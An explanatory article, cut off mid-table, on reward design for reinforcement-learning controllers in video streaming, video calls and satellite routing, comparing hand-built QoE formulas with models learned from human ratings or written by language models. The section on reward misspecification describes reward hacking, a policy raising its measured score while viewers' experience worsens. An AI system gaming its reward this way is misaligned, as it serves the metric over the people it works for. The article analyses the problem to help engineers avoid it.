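# Learned reward models for reinforcement learning in networked systems, and how they go wrong

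## What does a learning controller in a network optimise?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and feedback. A program acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. The training procedure then adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Network engineers use reinforcement learning for decisions that software must make repeatedly under changing conditions, such as which video quality to download next or how fast a video call should send data. They have usually written the reward as a short formula. Some now train a neural network to predict how people would rate their experience and use its prediction as the reward. This is called a learned reward, and its errors differ from those of a formula.

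Most of the direct evidence on learned rewards in networks comes from two applications, streamed video and video calls.

### One video session as a learning problem

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a bigger file. The player on the viewer's device downloads the chunks in order into a buffer, which holds video that has arrived but not yet played. The cuts fall at the same moments in every version, so the player can change bitrate at any chunk boundary. This is called adaptive bitrate (ABR) streaming, and the ABR algorithm is the software that picks each chunk's bitrate. The player cannot start a chunk until all of it has arrived. If the buffer empties before the next chunk arrives, the picture freezes, which is called a stall or rebuffering.

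Older ABR algorithms follow fixed rules, such as "take the highest bitrate below the predicted throughput" (throughput is the amount of data that arrives per second). Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, replaced these rules with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) describes their system, Pensieve, as widely studied and uses it as a test case.

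Reinforcement learning describes each choice in terms of a state, an action and a reward. When a chunk has just arrived and the player must request the next one, the state is the information on which the choice depends. In Pensieve it consists of the throughput during each of the last eight downloads, the time each download took, the size of the next chunk at every bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left, and the bitrate of the last chunk. For a video with six bitrates, that makes 25 numbers. The action is the bitrate of the next chunk, which for the paper's test video was one of six values between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. The buffer then grows or shrinks depending on how quickly the chunk downloads, and the player receives the reward for that chunk as a single number. The test video ran for a little over three minutes and had 48 chunks, so this cycle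 repeated 48 times.

The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Pensieve's policy is a small neural network that outputs a probability for each bitrate. Training aims to raise the return, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards in a session, where a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Mao and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so the last of 48 chunks still counts for about 62% as much as the first. Later rewards matter because one large chunk can drain the buffer and force the next several down to poor quality. A program that maximised only the next reward would make such choices repeatedly.

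The policy was trained in a simulator that replays recorded throughput and simulates 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes. The simulator subtracts each chunk's download time from the buffer, then adds the chunk's playing time when it arrives. If the download takes longer than the buffer lasts, the difference is a stall. A second network, the critic, learns alongside the policy to predict the return from each state. Training makes a choice more probable in similar states if it leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less probable if the return is lower. An extra term in the update keeps the policy trying varied actions early on.

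This procedure gives the program no examples of good streaming, so the policy learns how to handle stalls and picture quality only from the reward.

### The same problem in a video call

A video call cannot buffer much video, because the delay would disrupt the conversation. The controller in a call decides how fast to send. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation for Quality of Experience Optimization* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft Teams does this. The receiving device estimates the available bandwidth, which is the capacity that other traffic leaves free at the path's bottleneck, and reports it to the sender. The sender uses the estimate to set target bitrates for its audio and video encoders.

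A bandwidth estimate that is too high makes the sender transmit more than the path can carry. Packets then queue, arrive unevenly or get lost, and the people on a video call get frozen video, sudden changes of resolution, garbled speech, and sound that drifts out of sync with the picture. An estimate that is too low avoids these faults but makes the call look and sound worse than the network would have allowed, and the participants have no way of knowing it. The two errors don't feel equally bad to participants, and a reward has to set a penalty for each.

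The action is the estimate itself, a number of bits per second rather than a choice among six options. The device cannot observe the true state of the network (link capacity, competing traffic), so the policy works from observations, which are nine measurements such as receiving rate, delay, packet loss and jitter (the unevenness of packet arrivals), taken over recent windows of 60 and 600 milliseconds. The reward is a weighted average of an audio-quality score and a video-quality score. Both scores come from models that Khairy and colleagues trained on human ratings, whereas Pensieve calculates its reward with a formula.

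### What the network measures and what people notice

Throughput, delay, packet loss and stall time are measures of quality of service (QoS), which instruments can record without asking users. Quality of experience (QoE) is how good the service seems to the person using it. The two are related, but Khairy and colleagues call the correlation context-dependent and poorly understood. For example, the same increase in bitrate may make no visible difference on a small phone screen but an obvious one on a television.

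The direct way to measure QoE is to have people watch or listen to a session and score it, commonly on a five-point scale. The mean of their scores is the mean opinion score (MOS), which can hide wide disagreement between raters. In *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined a public dataset in which 32 people had rated each of 1,350 streaming sessions from 0 to 100, and found that the ratings for some sessions spanned the entire scale.

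Panels of raters are too slow to score every chunk of a training run, so researchers also use computed substitutes. A common one for picture quality is VMAF, which compares a compressed video with the original and returns a score from 0 to 100, using a model that its developers fitted to human judgements. VMAF does not account for stalls, so Huang and colleagues combine it with stall times and bitrates in their model of viewer experience.

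### The linear formula

The reward in the Pensieve paper is older than Pensieve. Mao and colleagues took it from work on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller scores possible sequences of next actions and takes the first action of the best one. For a video of N chunks the formula is

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, and q maps a bitrate to a quality value. Tₙ is the stall time, in seconds, that downloading the chunk caused, and μ is the penalty per second of stall. The last sum penalises every change in quality between neighbouring chunks, upward or downward, with a weight of 1.

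In the basic version, QoE_lin, quality is the bitrate in megabits per second and the stall weight μ is 4.3. This is also the top bitrate of the test video, so one second of stall cancels the score for a whole four-second chunk at that bitrate. A logarithmic version, for viewers who gain less and less from each increase in bitrate, has a stall weight of 2.66. A third version, which favours high definition, gives the three lower bitrates 1, 2 and 3 points and the three higher ones 12, 15 and 20, with a stall weight of 8.

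Later work kept the formula. *PPO-ABR* (2023) uses the same constants, 4.3 and 2.66, and *SABR* (2025) still scores its sessions on quality, stalls and smoothness, and includes Pensieve among its baselines. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) writes the same quantity chunk by chunk, which is easier to work through by hand.

Suppose a link carries a steady 2 megabits per second, each chunk lasts four seconds, and the buffer holds eight seconds of video at the start of a four-chunk stretch. The link and the two sessions below are invented, but the bitrates and the rules for the buffer and stalls come from Pensieve.

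| Session | Chunk | Bitrate (Mbps) | Buffer before (s) | Download (s) | Stall (s) | Quality change | Score, μ = 4.3 | Score, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1.20 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 0 | – | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Cautious | 2 | 1.20 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Cautious | 3 | 1.85 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Cautious | 4 | 1.85 | 11.5 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
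| Cautious | Total | | | | 0 | 0.65 | **5.45** | **5.45** |
| Greedy | 1 | 2.85 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 0 | – | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Greedy | 2 | 2.85 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Greedy | 3 | 2.85 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 0 | −1.88 | 0.65 |
| Greedy | 4 | 1.85 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Greedy | Total | | | | 1.1 | 1.00 | **4.67** | **7.20** |

The greedy session does well for two chunks by drawing down its buffer. Each chunk at 2.85 megabits per second holds 11.4 megabits and takes 5.7 seconds to arrive, but adds only four seconds of video. By the third chunk the buffer holds 4.6 seconds, so the picture freezes for 1.1 seconds. At a stall weight of 4.3, that freeze subtracts 4.73 points, more than the chunk's quality adds, and the cautious session scores higher, 5.45 to 4.67. At a weight of 2, with the same link, downloads and picture on the screen, the freeze subtracts 2.2 points and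 the greedy session scores higher, 7.20 to 5.45. The order flips at a weight of about 3.6.

The totals also don't count the buffer left at the end of each session, which is 11.8 seconds for the cautious one and 4.3 for the greedy one. The difference would show up only in the rewards of later chunks, which is the practical reason for training on the return over a whole session.

Real policies follow the formula just as closely. Mao and colleagues describe a session in which Pensieve, trained on the high-definition version of the formula, downloaded chunks at 300 kilobits per second, the lowest quality available, until the buffer was large enough. It then jumped straight to 1,850 kilobits per second and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. This plan is sensible because the formula gives 12 points for the lowest high-definition bitrate and only 3 for the one below it. If a particular viewer would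 not put up with the low-quality opening, the problem is with the formula.

The same caution applies to Pensieve's main result, an average QoE 12% to 25% above the best existing algorithm. "QoE" here means the output of the formula used to train the policy, not viewers' ratings. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning optimises a given formula better than the earlier methods did in those tests, but it is evidence about viewers only to the extent that the formula reflects what they want. The paper attributes much of the gain to a reduction in rebuffering of roughly 11% to 33%. That is somewhat stronger evidence of a benefit to viewers, since most presumably want fewer stalls, whatever weight the formula gives them.

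### When the reward is wrong

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward measures and what the designers want. Reward hacking is a policy raising its measured reward while the intended outcome gets worse. (Theorists have a formal definition of hacking as well, but the plain one is enough here.)

The example can illustrate both reward misspecification and reward hacking. Suppose a weight of 4.3 exactly reflects how much viewers dislike stalls, but an engineer writes 2. The reward is then misspecified before any training has happened. If training starts from a policy that behaves like the cautious session, a shift to greedy behaviour raises the measured score from 5.45 to 7.20. Training therefore pushes the policy that way, and the training curve would look excellent throughout, but by the viewers' own standard the session's score falls from 5.45 to 4.67. This is reward hacking,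 and it requires neither a bug nor any intent to deceive.

A misspecified reward does not always favour the wrong behaviour. If the engineer had written 4.0, the weight would still be wrong, but the greedy session would score 5.00, less than the cautious one. An error in the reward does harm when it changes which behaviour scores highest, and even a large error can be harmless if it preserves the ranking. The average error over many sessions is therefore an unreliable guide to how much harm the error will do.

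When a hand-built reward formula is wrong, it is because its author chose a poor weight, left out a term, or used bitrate as a measure of quality on a screen where bitrate does not track quality. Anyone can read the formula and dispute those choices. Errors in a learned reward come from its data or its fit. The raters may have been few or unrepresentative, the rated sessions may not resemble those the new policy will produce, or the reward model may have fitted the ratings badly where it had little data. None of this is visible in the model's parameters, and the error can be negligible for ordinary sessions and large for unusual ones.

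Huang and colleagues found this trade-off when they fitted a neural network and a linear formula to the same ratings. The formula was much like Pensieve's, except that its weights were learned from the data and it gave increases and decreases in quality separate weights. The neural network agreed more often with the raters about which of two sessions was better, but it generalised less well and was less stable. The linear model combines the two sorts of reward, because people chose its terms but fitted its weights to data, so it can go wrong in the ways that either sort can.

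## Why replace a hand-built formula with a learned model?

The linear formula is widely used, which lets researchers compare results across papers. But Peroni and Gorinsky (2024) point out in *Quality of Experience in Video Streaming* that the MPC paper introduced the formula without viewer tests, and without validating either the choice of terms or the assumption that they can be added together. Later variants replaced bitrate with better measures of picture quality but kept that assumption.

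### How much is a second of stall worth?

Experiments with viewers have not established what the weights should be. Duanmu's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Streaming*, reviews these experiments. In an early one, a one-second stall was as bad as losing 100 kilobits per second of bitrate. A larger follow-up found an effect eight times as strong. Duanmu attributes such differences to the videos, encoders and screens used in each experiment. In the worked example, roughly halving the stall weight reversed the order of the cautious and greedy sessions, so an eightfold difference could easily make the wrong policy score higher.

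The choice of formula also affects which algorithm looks best. Peroni and Gorinsky used ten experience models, eight of which they first fitted to human ratings, to score sessions from four ABR algorithms in a public dataset. A simple throughput rule came first under five of the models, a buffer-based rule under four, MPC under one and Pensieve under none. Some leads were tiny (0.02% in one case). But one of the ten models, the linear bitrate formula with refitted weights, placed Pensieve last by a wide margin, at 37.6 against 58.9 for the winner. Pensieve may have done poorly because its training reward used hand-set weights, or because the networks in the dataset differed from those it was trained on.

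Peroni and Gorinsky also document research practices that hide these problems. Researchers often evaluate an algorithm with the same formula they used to design it, which gives it an unfair advantage over other algorithms and can't reveal an error in the formula. Some researchers report percentage gains on a scale that has no meaningful zero. In the Pensieve paper's figures, the basic formula gives values from about −0.5 to 3, so near zero a rise too small for any viewer to notice can count as an improvement of 100% or 1,000%. Others apply a model to sessions that its builders excluded, such as clips under a minute long or sessions with more than five stalls.

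### What a weighted sum leaves out

The linear formula multiplies total stall time by a constant, so two one-second freezes get the same penalty as one two-second freeze. Viewers in the experiments that Duanmu reviews preferred fewer freezes, even when each lasted longer, and several studies found that each additional second of a freeze bothered viewers less than the one before. A freeze also bothered viewers more when the picture had been good. The formula cannot represent this last effect because it adds the stall penalty to the quality score without letting either affect the other.

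The equal penalty for steps up and down in quality is also doubtful. In Duanmu's experiments, a chunk looked worse after a step down than when shown alone, and generally looked better after a step up. *Pensieve 5G* (2022), which runs Pensieve on a commercial 5G network, removes the formula's penalty for upward steps.

Viewers' ratings also depend on when a stall happens. In *SENSEI*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2020) inserted a one-second stall at a different point in each copy of a 25-second football clip and asked online workers to rate the copies. The best-rated copy scored over 40% higher than the worst, in which the stall coincided with a goal. They repeated the test on 16 videos with three kinds of fault, and 21 of the 48 resulting sets showed a gap of more than 40%. When the fault is a stall, the linear formula gives every copy in a set the same score.

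This is strong evidence against the formula, but it doesn't favour a neural network as such. Zhang and colleagues also tried a neural model of viewer experience on the football clip, and it predicted the lowest rating for a stall during ordinary play, because it associated sensitivity with motion on the screen. They succeeded by collecting more human data. They paid workers to rate damaged versions of each video, calculated a sensitivity weight for every chunk, and gave those weights to existing ABR algorithms, at a cost of about $31 per minute of video.

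### Gains that viewers don't notice

In the basic formula, raising a chunk from 2.85 to 4.3 megabits per second adds 1.45 points on any screen. That offsets the penalty for about a third of a second of stalling, so a policy will risk a stall for the higher bitrate even if the viewer can't see the difference. *Pensieve 5G* cites studies in which ultra-high-definition video brought a negligible improvement on a smartphone, and resolution beyond 4K only a minor one on an 8K television at a normal viewing distance. A reward based on bitrate would keep rising in both cases.

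*Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (2020) reports a more direct test. In its human ratings, Pensieve did statistically worse than a naive rule that follows throughput, and RDOS, an algorithm that uses a perceptual experience model, did best. The paper concludes that better models of experience matter more than better optimisation or bandwidth prediction. That conclusion deserves some caution because RDOS is the paper's own proposal and the algorithms differ in more than their rewards. The result is also not independent of Peroni and Gorinsky's comparison, since both use the same Waterloo collection of rated sessions.

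### The case for keeping the formula

The linear formula needs no ratings, and an engineer can tell from it, before any training, that each extra second of stall will lower the score and by how much, even on untested networks and videos. A neural network fitted to ratings gives no such guarantee unless its designers build one in.

A shortage of ratings matters most when conditions change. According to Duanmu, even a large viewing study covers at most a few thousand videos, a very small sample of what a streaming service might show. Public datasets differ considerably in picture quality, stall length and the size of quality changes, and flexible models that fit one dataset often do much worse on another. Simple formulas with fitted weights have remained highly competitive on existing benchmarks. Peroni and Gorinsky's comparison also gives little reason to favor learned models. Three of their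 ten models came from machine learning (a support vector machine, a random forest and a recurrent neural network), and each produced a different winner.

A simple formula can behave predictably and still be inaccurate. Peroni and Gorinsky fitted a straight line that predicted a session's rating from the sum of its chunks' picture quality, using sessions of seven chunks, and then applied it to 43 sessions of four chunks. The shorter sessions had smaller sums, so the line gave 39 of the 43 a score below 1 on a scale of 1 to 100, although the dataset's designers had chosen sessions that ran from bad to excellent. These scores are useless as a report of quality, but the line may do little harm as a reward, since it still rises with picture quality and so ranks sessions of equal length just as it did before. A flexible model applied outside the range of its training data can get the ranking wrong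 as well as the level of the scores.

### Keeping the formula and searching for its weights

Facebook tried a middle course on its web video player. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper with two of Pensieve's three authors on the team, kept a hand-built reward but left its numbers open:

r = w_b · b^(v_b) − w_d · d^(v_d) + w_c · [d > 0]

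Here b is the bitrate of the chunk, d is the stall time it caused, and the bracket equals 1 if there was any stall and 0 otherwise. The search had to find three weights and two exponents. This form is more flexible than Pensieve's, because an exponent below 1 on stall time makes each further second add a smaller penalty, and the last term can penalise the number of stalls separately from their length. It has no term for quality changes. The last term also has a plus sign as printed, so it penalises stalls only if w_c is negative, which a reader can quickly see from the formula.

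The team had no particular trade-off in mind. They wanted to beat the existing algorithm on both bitrate and stalls, and could not know in advance which weights would do it. So they treated the whole training procedure as a black box. Five numbers went in, reinforcement learning trained a policy to convergence in a simulator, and out came the policy's average video quality q and stall rate l on network recordings that it had not seen. The search looked for the weights w that

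maximise q(w), subject to l(w) / l_s ≤ C

where l_s is the stall rate of the existing algorithm and C is a limit. In the search that the paper describes, stall time could worsen by at most 5%.

Each trial of a set of weights requires a full training run, so trying every combination would take far too long. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials. It fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the results so far, then uses it to predict the outcome for untried weights and the uncertainty of each prediction. It next tries the weights with the largest expected improvement, discounted by the chance that they break the stall limit. Training is partly random, so the team ran it several times for each set of weights and gave the optimiser the spread of results too. The search started from 64 random sets of weights and reached the best available trade-offs between quality and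 stalls within three rounds. A few sets beat the existing algorithm on both.

The team did not change the form of the reward, the policy's inputs (predicted bandwidth, buffer level and the sizes of the next chunk), its neural network or the training method during the search. For deployment, they chose a policy from the region with the largest reduction in stalls, then replaced the neural policy with a linear approximation that engineers could check. In simulation, the replacement raised the average stall rate by 0.8% and the 95th percentile by 8.9%.

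Mao and colleagues then compared the new policy with the existing algorithm for a week, over more than 30 million sessions worldwide. Average bitrate rose by 1.6%, the stall rate fell by 0.4%, and people watched for 0.2% longer. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The bitrate gain was clear every day, and the new policy matched or beat the old one on stalls.

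These gains are small, but they come from an unusually large test with real users. The experiment compared a whole new system with an old one, so it can't show how much the weight search contributed. According to the paper, applying Bayesian optimisation directly to the policy is more practical than reinforcement learning when the policy is simple and has these few inputs. The search also found weights that met the engineers' targets for network and playback measures. It didn't test whether those targets matched what viewers wanted, and only the watch-time figure gives any evidence about that.

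This was early work, and a later result suggests that the approach can bring only small improvements. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) varied the fixed weights of the linear formula in a simulator built on a streaming service's bandwidth records and videos, and measured how often simulated viewers finished a video. Changing the weights made little difference, whether the controller was Pensieve or a version of MPC. The finding depends on how well the simulated viewers imitate real ones. If it holds, finding the best single set of weights for all viewers would gain little. The paper goes on to model each viewer separately.

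### Formulas written by language models

Bayesian optimisation can adjust the numbers in a formula but can't add a missing term. A language model can add one because it can write the reward as program code. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) distinguishes this from a second use, in which the language model itself judges the controller's actions.

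*LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) tested the code-writing approach on a simulated constellation of 140 satellites. Each satellite learns which neighbour should receive a packet next. One language-model agent proposes a reward, a second turns it into code and checks that the simulator supplies every variable, and a third reads the training results and suggests improvements. The cycle repeats until a policy trained on the new reward achieves higher goodput (data delivered per second) than one trained on the simulator's expert-written reward.

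To keep the search affordable, each candidate got only 0.2 seconds of simulated training, which still produced about 70,000 rewards. Rewards written by GPT-5.4 and by Claude Opus 4.6 both passed the expert's goodput by the third attempt. Casas and colleagues then trained new policies for a full second and ran them for 12 seconds without further learning, ten times for each reward:

| Source of the reward | Goodput (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Hops relative to shortest path |
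|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1,452 ± 132 | 85.7 ± 2.4 | 1.46 ± 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 ± 133 | 85.1 ± 3.0 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 ± 237 | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 1.57 ± 0.09 |

Both generated rewards beat the expert's in the short search but fell behind it in the longer test, by about 3% and 9% in goodput. Ten runs with spreads this wide don't firmly establish either gap, but the search selected rewards for doing well in a brief trial, and that advantage did not last. The Opus reward is also harder to read than the expert's. It ranks each satellite's neighbours by data rate and progress, measures queues relative to the best available option, and adds penalties for extra hops and for packets that bounce back and forth. An engineer can still inspect the code, but would need longer to predict what it rewards.

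Rozen-Schiff, Schiff and Schmid (2026) got better results on a related problem. In *Utility Function is All You Need*, they asked GPT-5 to write the function that tells a sender whether to speed up or slow down on a congested link. The sender follows the function's slope while it runs, so this is online learning rather than reinforcement learning with a trained policy, but the function plays the same role as a reward. They ran five connections with very different needs over one link and scored each function by how well it served the worst-off connection. The best functions from repeated attempts beat Hercules, a leading hand-designed protocol, by 37% on a cellular link, 67% on a satellite link and 142% on a broadband link. They treat these best results as an upper bound on what each way of prompting can do. Results depended heavily on the prompt and the model. Including the Hercules function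 in every prompt, without feedback, gave worse and less stable results than simply asking for a function, and about 80% of the functions from a smaller open model failed to compile.

Language models can thus take over much of the trial and error in writing a formula. In both studies, though, people still chose the measure of success, which was goodput in one and sending rate in the other. Neither study asked users to rate the result, so a generated formula could score well on these measures and still reward improvements that users don't notice.

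## How is a model of user experience trained and turned into a reward?

A reward based on people's ratings can, in principle, exclude improvements that nobody notices. To build one, researchers collect ratings, fit a model that predicts them, and convert its predictions into a number that the controller can receive after every chunk. Huang and colleagues built one such system, Jade, for streamed video. *Progressive Learning with Human Feedback for Personalized Adaptive Video Streaming* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes another, Q+, which uses the same ratings and trains a separate model for each viewer.

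### Where the ratings come from

The ratings come from SQoE-IV, a public dataset that a University of Waterloo team collected for *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming*. The team compressed each of five 32-second clips (slides, a video game, an animated film, wildlife and sport) with two encoders at 13 bitrates. They streamed the clips to a real video player over an emulated network, using five ABR algorithms and nine recorded network traces for each of three kinds of screen, which gives 5 × 2 × 5 × 9 × 3 = 1,350 sessions. They then rebuilt each session as a video from the player's log, leaving out the start-up delay and the first chunk, so the raters saw seven four-second chunks plus any stalls.

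Of the 97 people who took part, 33 used only a phone, 32 only a desktop monitor and 32 only a 4K television. Each session therefore has ratings from about 32 people, and nobody rated all 1,350. (Later papers describe a single panel of 31 or 32 people.) Each person spent about five and a half hours in the laboratory over three days and scored each session they watched from 0 to 100. They also had to press a key whenever the video stalled, which showed whether they were paying attention. The team discarded ratings for sessions in which the person missed a stall, and excluded five people entirely.

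The SQoE-IV dataset covers only a small fraction of possible streaming sessions. In *A Knowledge-Driven Quality-of-Experience Model for Adaptive Streaming Videos*, Duanmu, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out that the number of possible bitrate sequences is the number of bitrates raised to the power of the number of chunks. With 13 bitrates and seven chunks, there are about 63 million sequences, before counting stalls or differences between videos, while SQoE-IV has 1,350 sessions.

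### How far do raters disagree?

Huang and colleagues found a gap of at least 50 points between the highest and lowest scores for almost every session. Some raters gave scores as low as zero, while at least one never went below about 60. Scores ranged from 10 to 80 even among sessions with the same picture quality (a VMAF of 70) and more than a second of stalling.

Raters' scores differ partly because people use the scale differently and partly because they like different things. *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* measured both. The most tolerant tenth of raters were about 20% more tolerant of the same faults than the least tolerant tenth. Their tastes also differed, with one rater 40% more sensitive to picture quality and another 50% more sensitive to stalls. About 90% of raters preferred video that changes in quality to video that stays at low quality,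 and the other 10% preferred the reverse.

A mean score mixes differences in how strongly raters feel with differences in how they use the scale. Suppose one rater gives session X 90 and session Y 10, while two others give X 50 and Y 60. X has the higher mean, 63 to 43, although two of the three raters prefer Y. The mean may be a fair summary if the first rater really cares that much more. If that rater just tends to give extreme scores, the mean ranks the sessions in the wrong order, and so will a model that predicts the mean perfectly.

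Jiang and colleagues correlated the scores of every pair of raters and found most correlations below 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For most pairs, then, one rater's scores barely help predict the other's.

Raters plainly differ, but probably by less than a correlation of 0.2 between them suggests. The Waterloo team found that a rater's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the mean scores, which would normally require raters to correlate with each other at about 0.4. The team had removed inattentive ratings and aligned the scores from different days, which may partly explain the closer agreement in its data. Jiang and colleagues' accuracy tests include a single linear formula that correlates with individual raters at 0.58 on average. Two people who both follow the same formula that closely should correlate with each other at about 0.3.

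### Learning from pairs instead of scores

People use rating scales differently, so Jade compares scores only when they come from the same person. Huang and colleagues believe it is the first ABR system based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on human preferences supplies the reward. RLHF is also used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jade's feedback comes from the existing SQoE-IV ratings, however, so the raters never saw the results of Jade's own policies.

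For each pair of sessions i and j that one person rated, let *a* be 1 if the person gave i the higher score, −1 if j scored higher, and 0 for equal scores. The model gives the sessions scores rᵢ and rⱼ, and training reduces this loss:

−log σ(a(rᵢ − rⱼ)) + (1 − |a|)(rᵢ − rⱼ)²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The first term is the pairwise loss and the second handles ties.

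Suppose a rater gives session A 80 and session B 60, and a half-trained model gives A 0.3 and B 0.5. Then *a* is 1 and the difference in the model's scores is −0.2. Since σ(−0.2) is 0.45, the loss is 0.80. Training pushes A's score up and B's down. The loss falls to 0.31 when A's score is 1.0 above B's, and to 0.05 when it is 3.0 above. If the rater had given both sessions 70, *a* would be 0 and the first term would stay at 0.69 whatever the model's scores. Only the second term would then affect training. It adds 0.04 when the scores differ by 0.2 and 1.0 when they differ by 1.0, so training would bring the scores closer together.

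This loss also determines how the model scores sessions when raters disagree. If three people in four prefer A, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.75, which puts r_A about 1.1 above r_B. If 99 in 100 prefer A, the best difference is about 4.6. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people agree on the order, and is a poor measure of how much better one session is. A slight fault that everyone notices can produce a wider gap than a serious one that divides the raters. Training also discards the size of each rater's preference, since 61 against 60 counts the same as 100 against 0.

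Huang and colleagues trained two models with this loss. The neural model takes the VMAF, bitrate and stall time of seven chunks (21 numbers), passes them through three layers of 128 units and outputs a score. The linear model is the refitted version of Pensieve's formula described earlier, and its weights penalise a drop in quality about ten times as heavily as an equal rise (1.37 against 0.13).

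### How accurate is the model?

Huang and colleagues test the models with the identity rate, the share of session pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the person who rated them. When a rater gave two sessions the same score, the model counts as right if its two scores are within 5% of each other. The table gives most of their results on SQoE-IV.

| Model | Form | Identity rate |
|---|---|---|
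| MPC's formula | Linear, bitrate | 61.21% |
| Pensieve's formula | Linear, bitrate | 61.25% |
| P.1203 (an international standard) | Random forest | 64.86% |
| KSQI | Fitted curves, VMAF | 66.70% |
| Comyco's formula | Linear, VMAF | 66.95% |
| Jade, linear | Linear, VMAF | 67.26% |
| Ranking by the true mean scores | – | 72.15% |
| Jade, neural | Neural network, VMAF | 75.47% |

A model that gives each session one score for everybody can't reach 100%, because raters disagree. The row for the true mean scores shows how a perfect predictor of the MOS would do. The best linear model falls almost five points short of that, so the simple form of linear models limits them more than the choice to predict an average does. The neural model beats the true mean scores by 3.3 points, and Huang and colleagues take this as proof that models based on the MOS can't accurately describe what users experience.

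A single ranking can agree with more raters than the mean does, as the example with sessions X and Y showed, but the way the paper split its data makes the size of the gain uncertain. It reports 5.77 million pairs for training and 1.44 million for testing, almost exactly an 80/20 split. Holding out 20% of the sessions would have left only about 4% of all pairs with two held-out sessions, so the paper probably split the pairs instead. In that case, the sessions in a test pair would usually have appeared in training as parts of other pairs. A neural network can memorise how particular sessions rank, while a formula with four weights can memorise almost nothing.

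The rule for ties is another weak point. Scores of 1.0 and 1.2 are too far apart to count as a tie, but adding 10 to both brings them within 2% of each other without changing their order or the training loss. A model can therefore do better on ties just because its scores are large.

The older formulas were also at a disadvantage, because their designers had set the weights by hand or fitted them to other data. Still, every VMAF model beat every bitrate formula, which supports the modest conclusion that VMAF is a better measure of quality than bitrate for this purpose.

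### Using the size of a preference

Q+ is meant to recover some of the information that Jade's loss discards. Its training data come from one person's ratings over several sittings. The Waterloo raters scored some sessions twice, in different sittings, and Jiang and colleagues found that the same rater's two scores could be far apart. The raters ranked the sessions more consistently, with most rank correlations above 0.6, so Jiang and colleagues train Q+ only on comparisons within a sitting.

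Their argument for personal models is based on the low correlations between different people's scores. Those correlations aren't strictly comparable with the 0.6 for repeated scores, because the Waterloo team chose the repeated sessions to cover the whole range from bad to good, and people score more consistently when sessions differ a lot.

Q+ compares sessions in two ways. An ordinal comparison identifies which of two sessions the person scored higher, and treats a difference of less than 10 points as a tie. A cardinal comparison identifies which of two *pairs* of sessions had the larger difference in scores, with a tie threshold of 20 points. If someone scores sessions A, B and C at 90, 60 and 55, A ranks above B, and B ties with C. The gap is 30 points between A and B but only 5 between B and C, so the preference for A over B is stronger than any preference between B and C.

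The ordinal loss works much like Jade's. For the cardinal comparison, the model's probability that the first gap is larger is

σ(|r_A − r_B| − |r_B − r_C|)

If the model scores A, B and C at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.1. The difference between the gaps is 0.4, so the probability is σ(0.4), or 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. Training can reduce the loss by moving A and B further apart or B and C closer together. The full loss adds this term to the ordinal loss for both pairs.

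Comparing pairs of sessions with other pairs produces many training examples from a few ratings. If a viewer scores five sessions in one sitting, those scores give 10 pairs of sessions and 45 comparisons between pairs. The comparisons contain only five ratings' worth of evidence about the viewer, so a model that fits all 45 may have learned very little about sessions unlike those five.

### Building in what is already known

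Restricting what the model can learn is one way to cope with scarce ratings. It also prevents obvious mistakes, such as giving a longer stall a higher score, as Jade's neural model sometimes does.

The Knowledge-driven Streaming Quality Index (KSQI), the model that Duanmu and colleagues propose, does this with explicit constraints. It scores each chunk as Q = P + S + A, where P is picture quality, S is the penalty for a stall and A is the adjustment for a change in quality. S depends on the stall's length τ and on the quality p of the chunk before it. A depends on the current quality and the size of the change. Duanmu and colleagues did not choose formulas for S and A. They went through earlier viewing experiments and wrote the findings as inequalities, including these:

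| Finding | Constraint |
|---|---|
| A longer stall is never better | S(p, τ₁) ≥ S(p, τ₂) when τ₁ ≤ τ₂ |
| A stall hurts more after a better picture | S(p₁, τ) ≥ S(p₂, τ) when p₁ ≤ p₂ |
| Two stalls are at least as bad as one of the same total length | S(p, τ₁) + S(p, τ₂) ≤ S(p, τ₁ + τ₂) |
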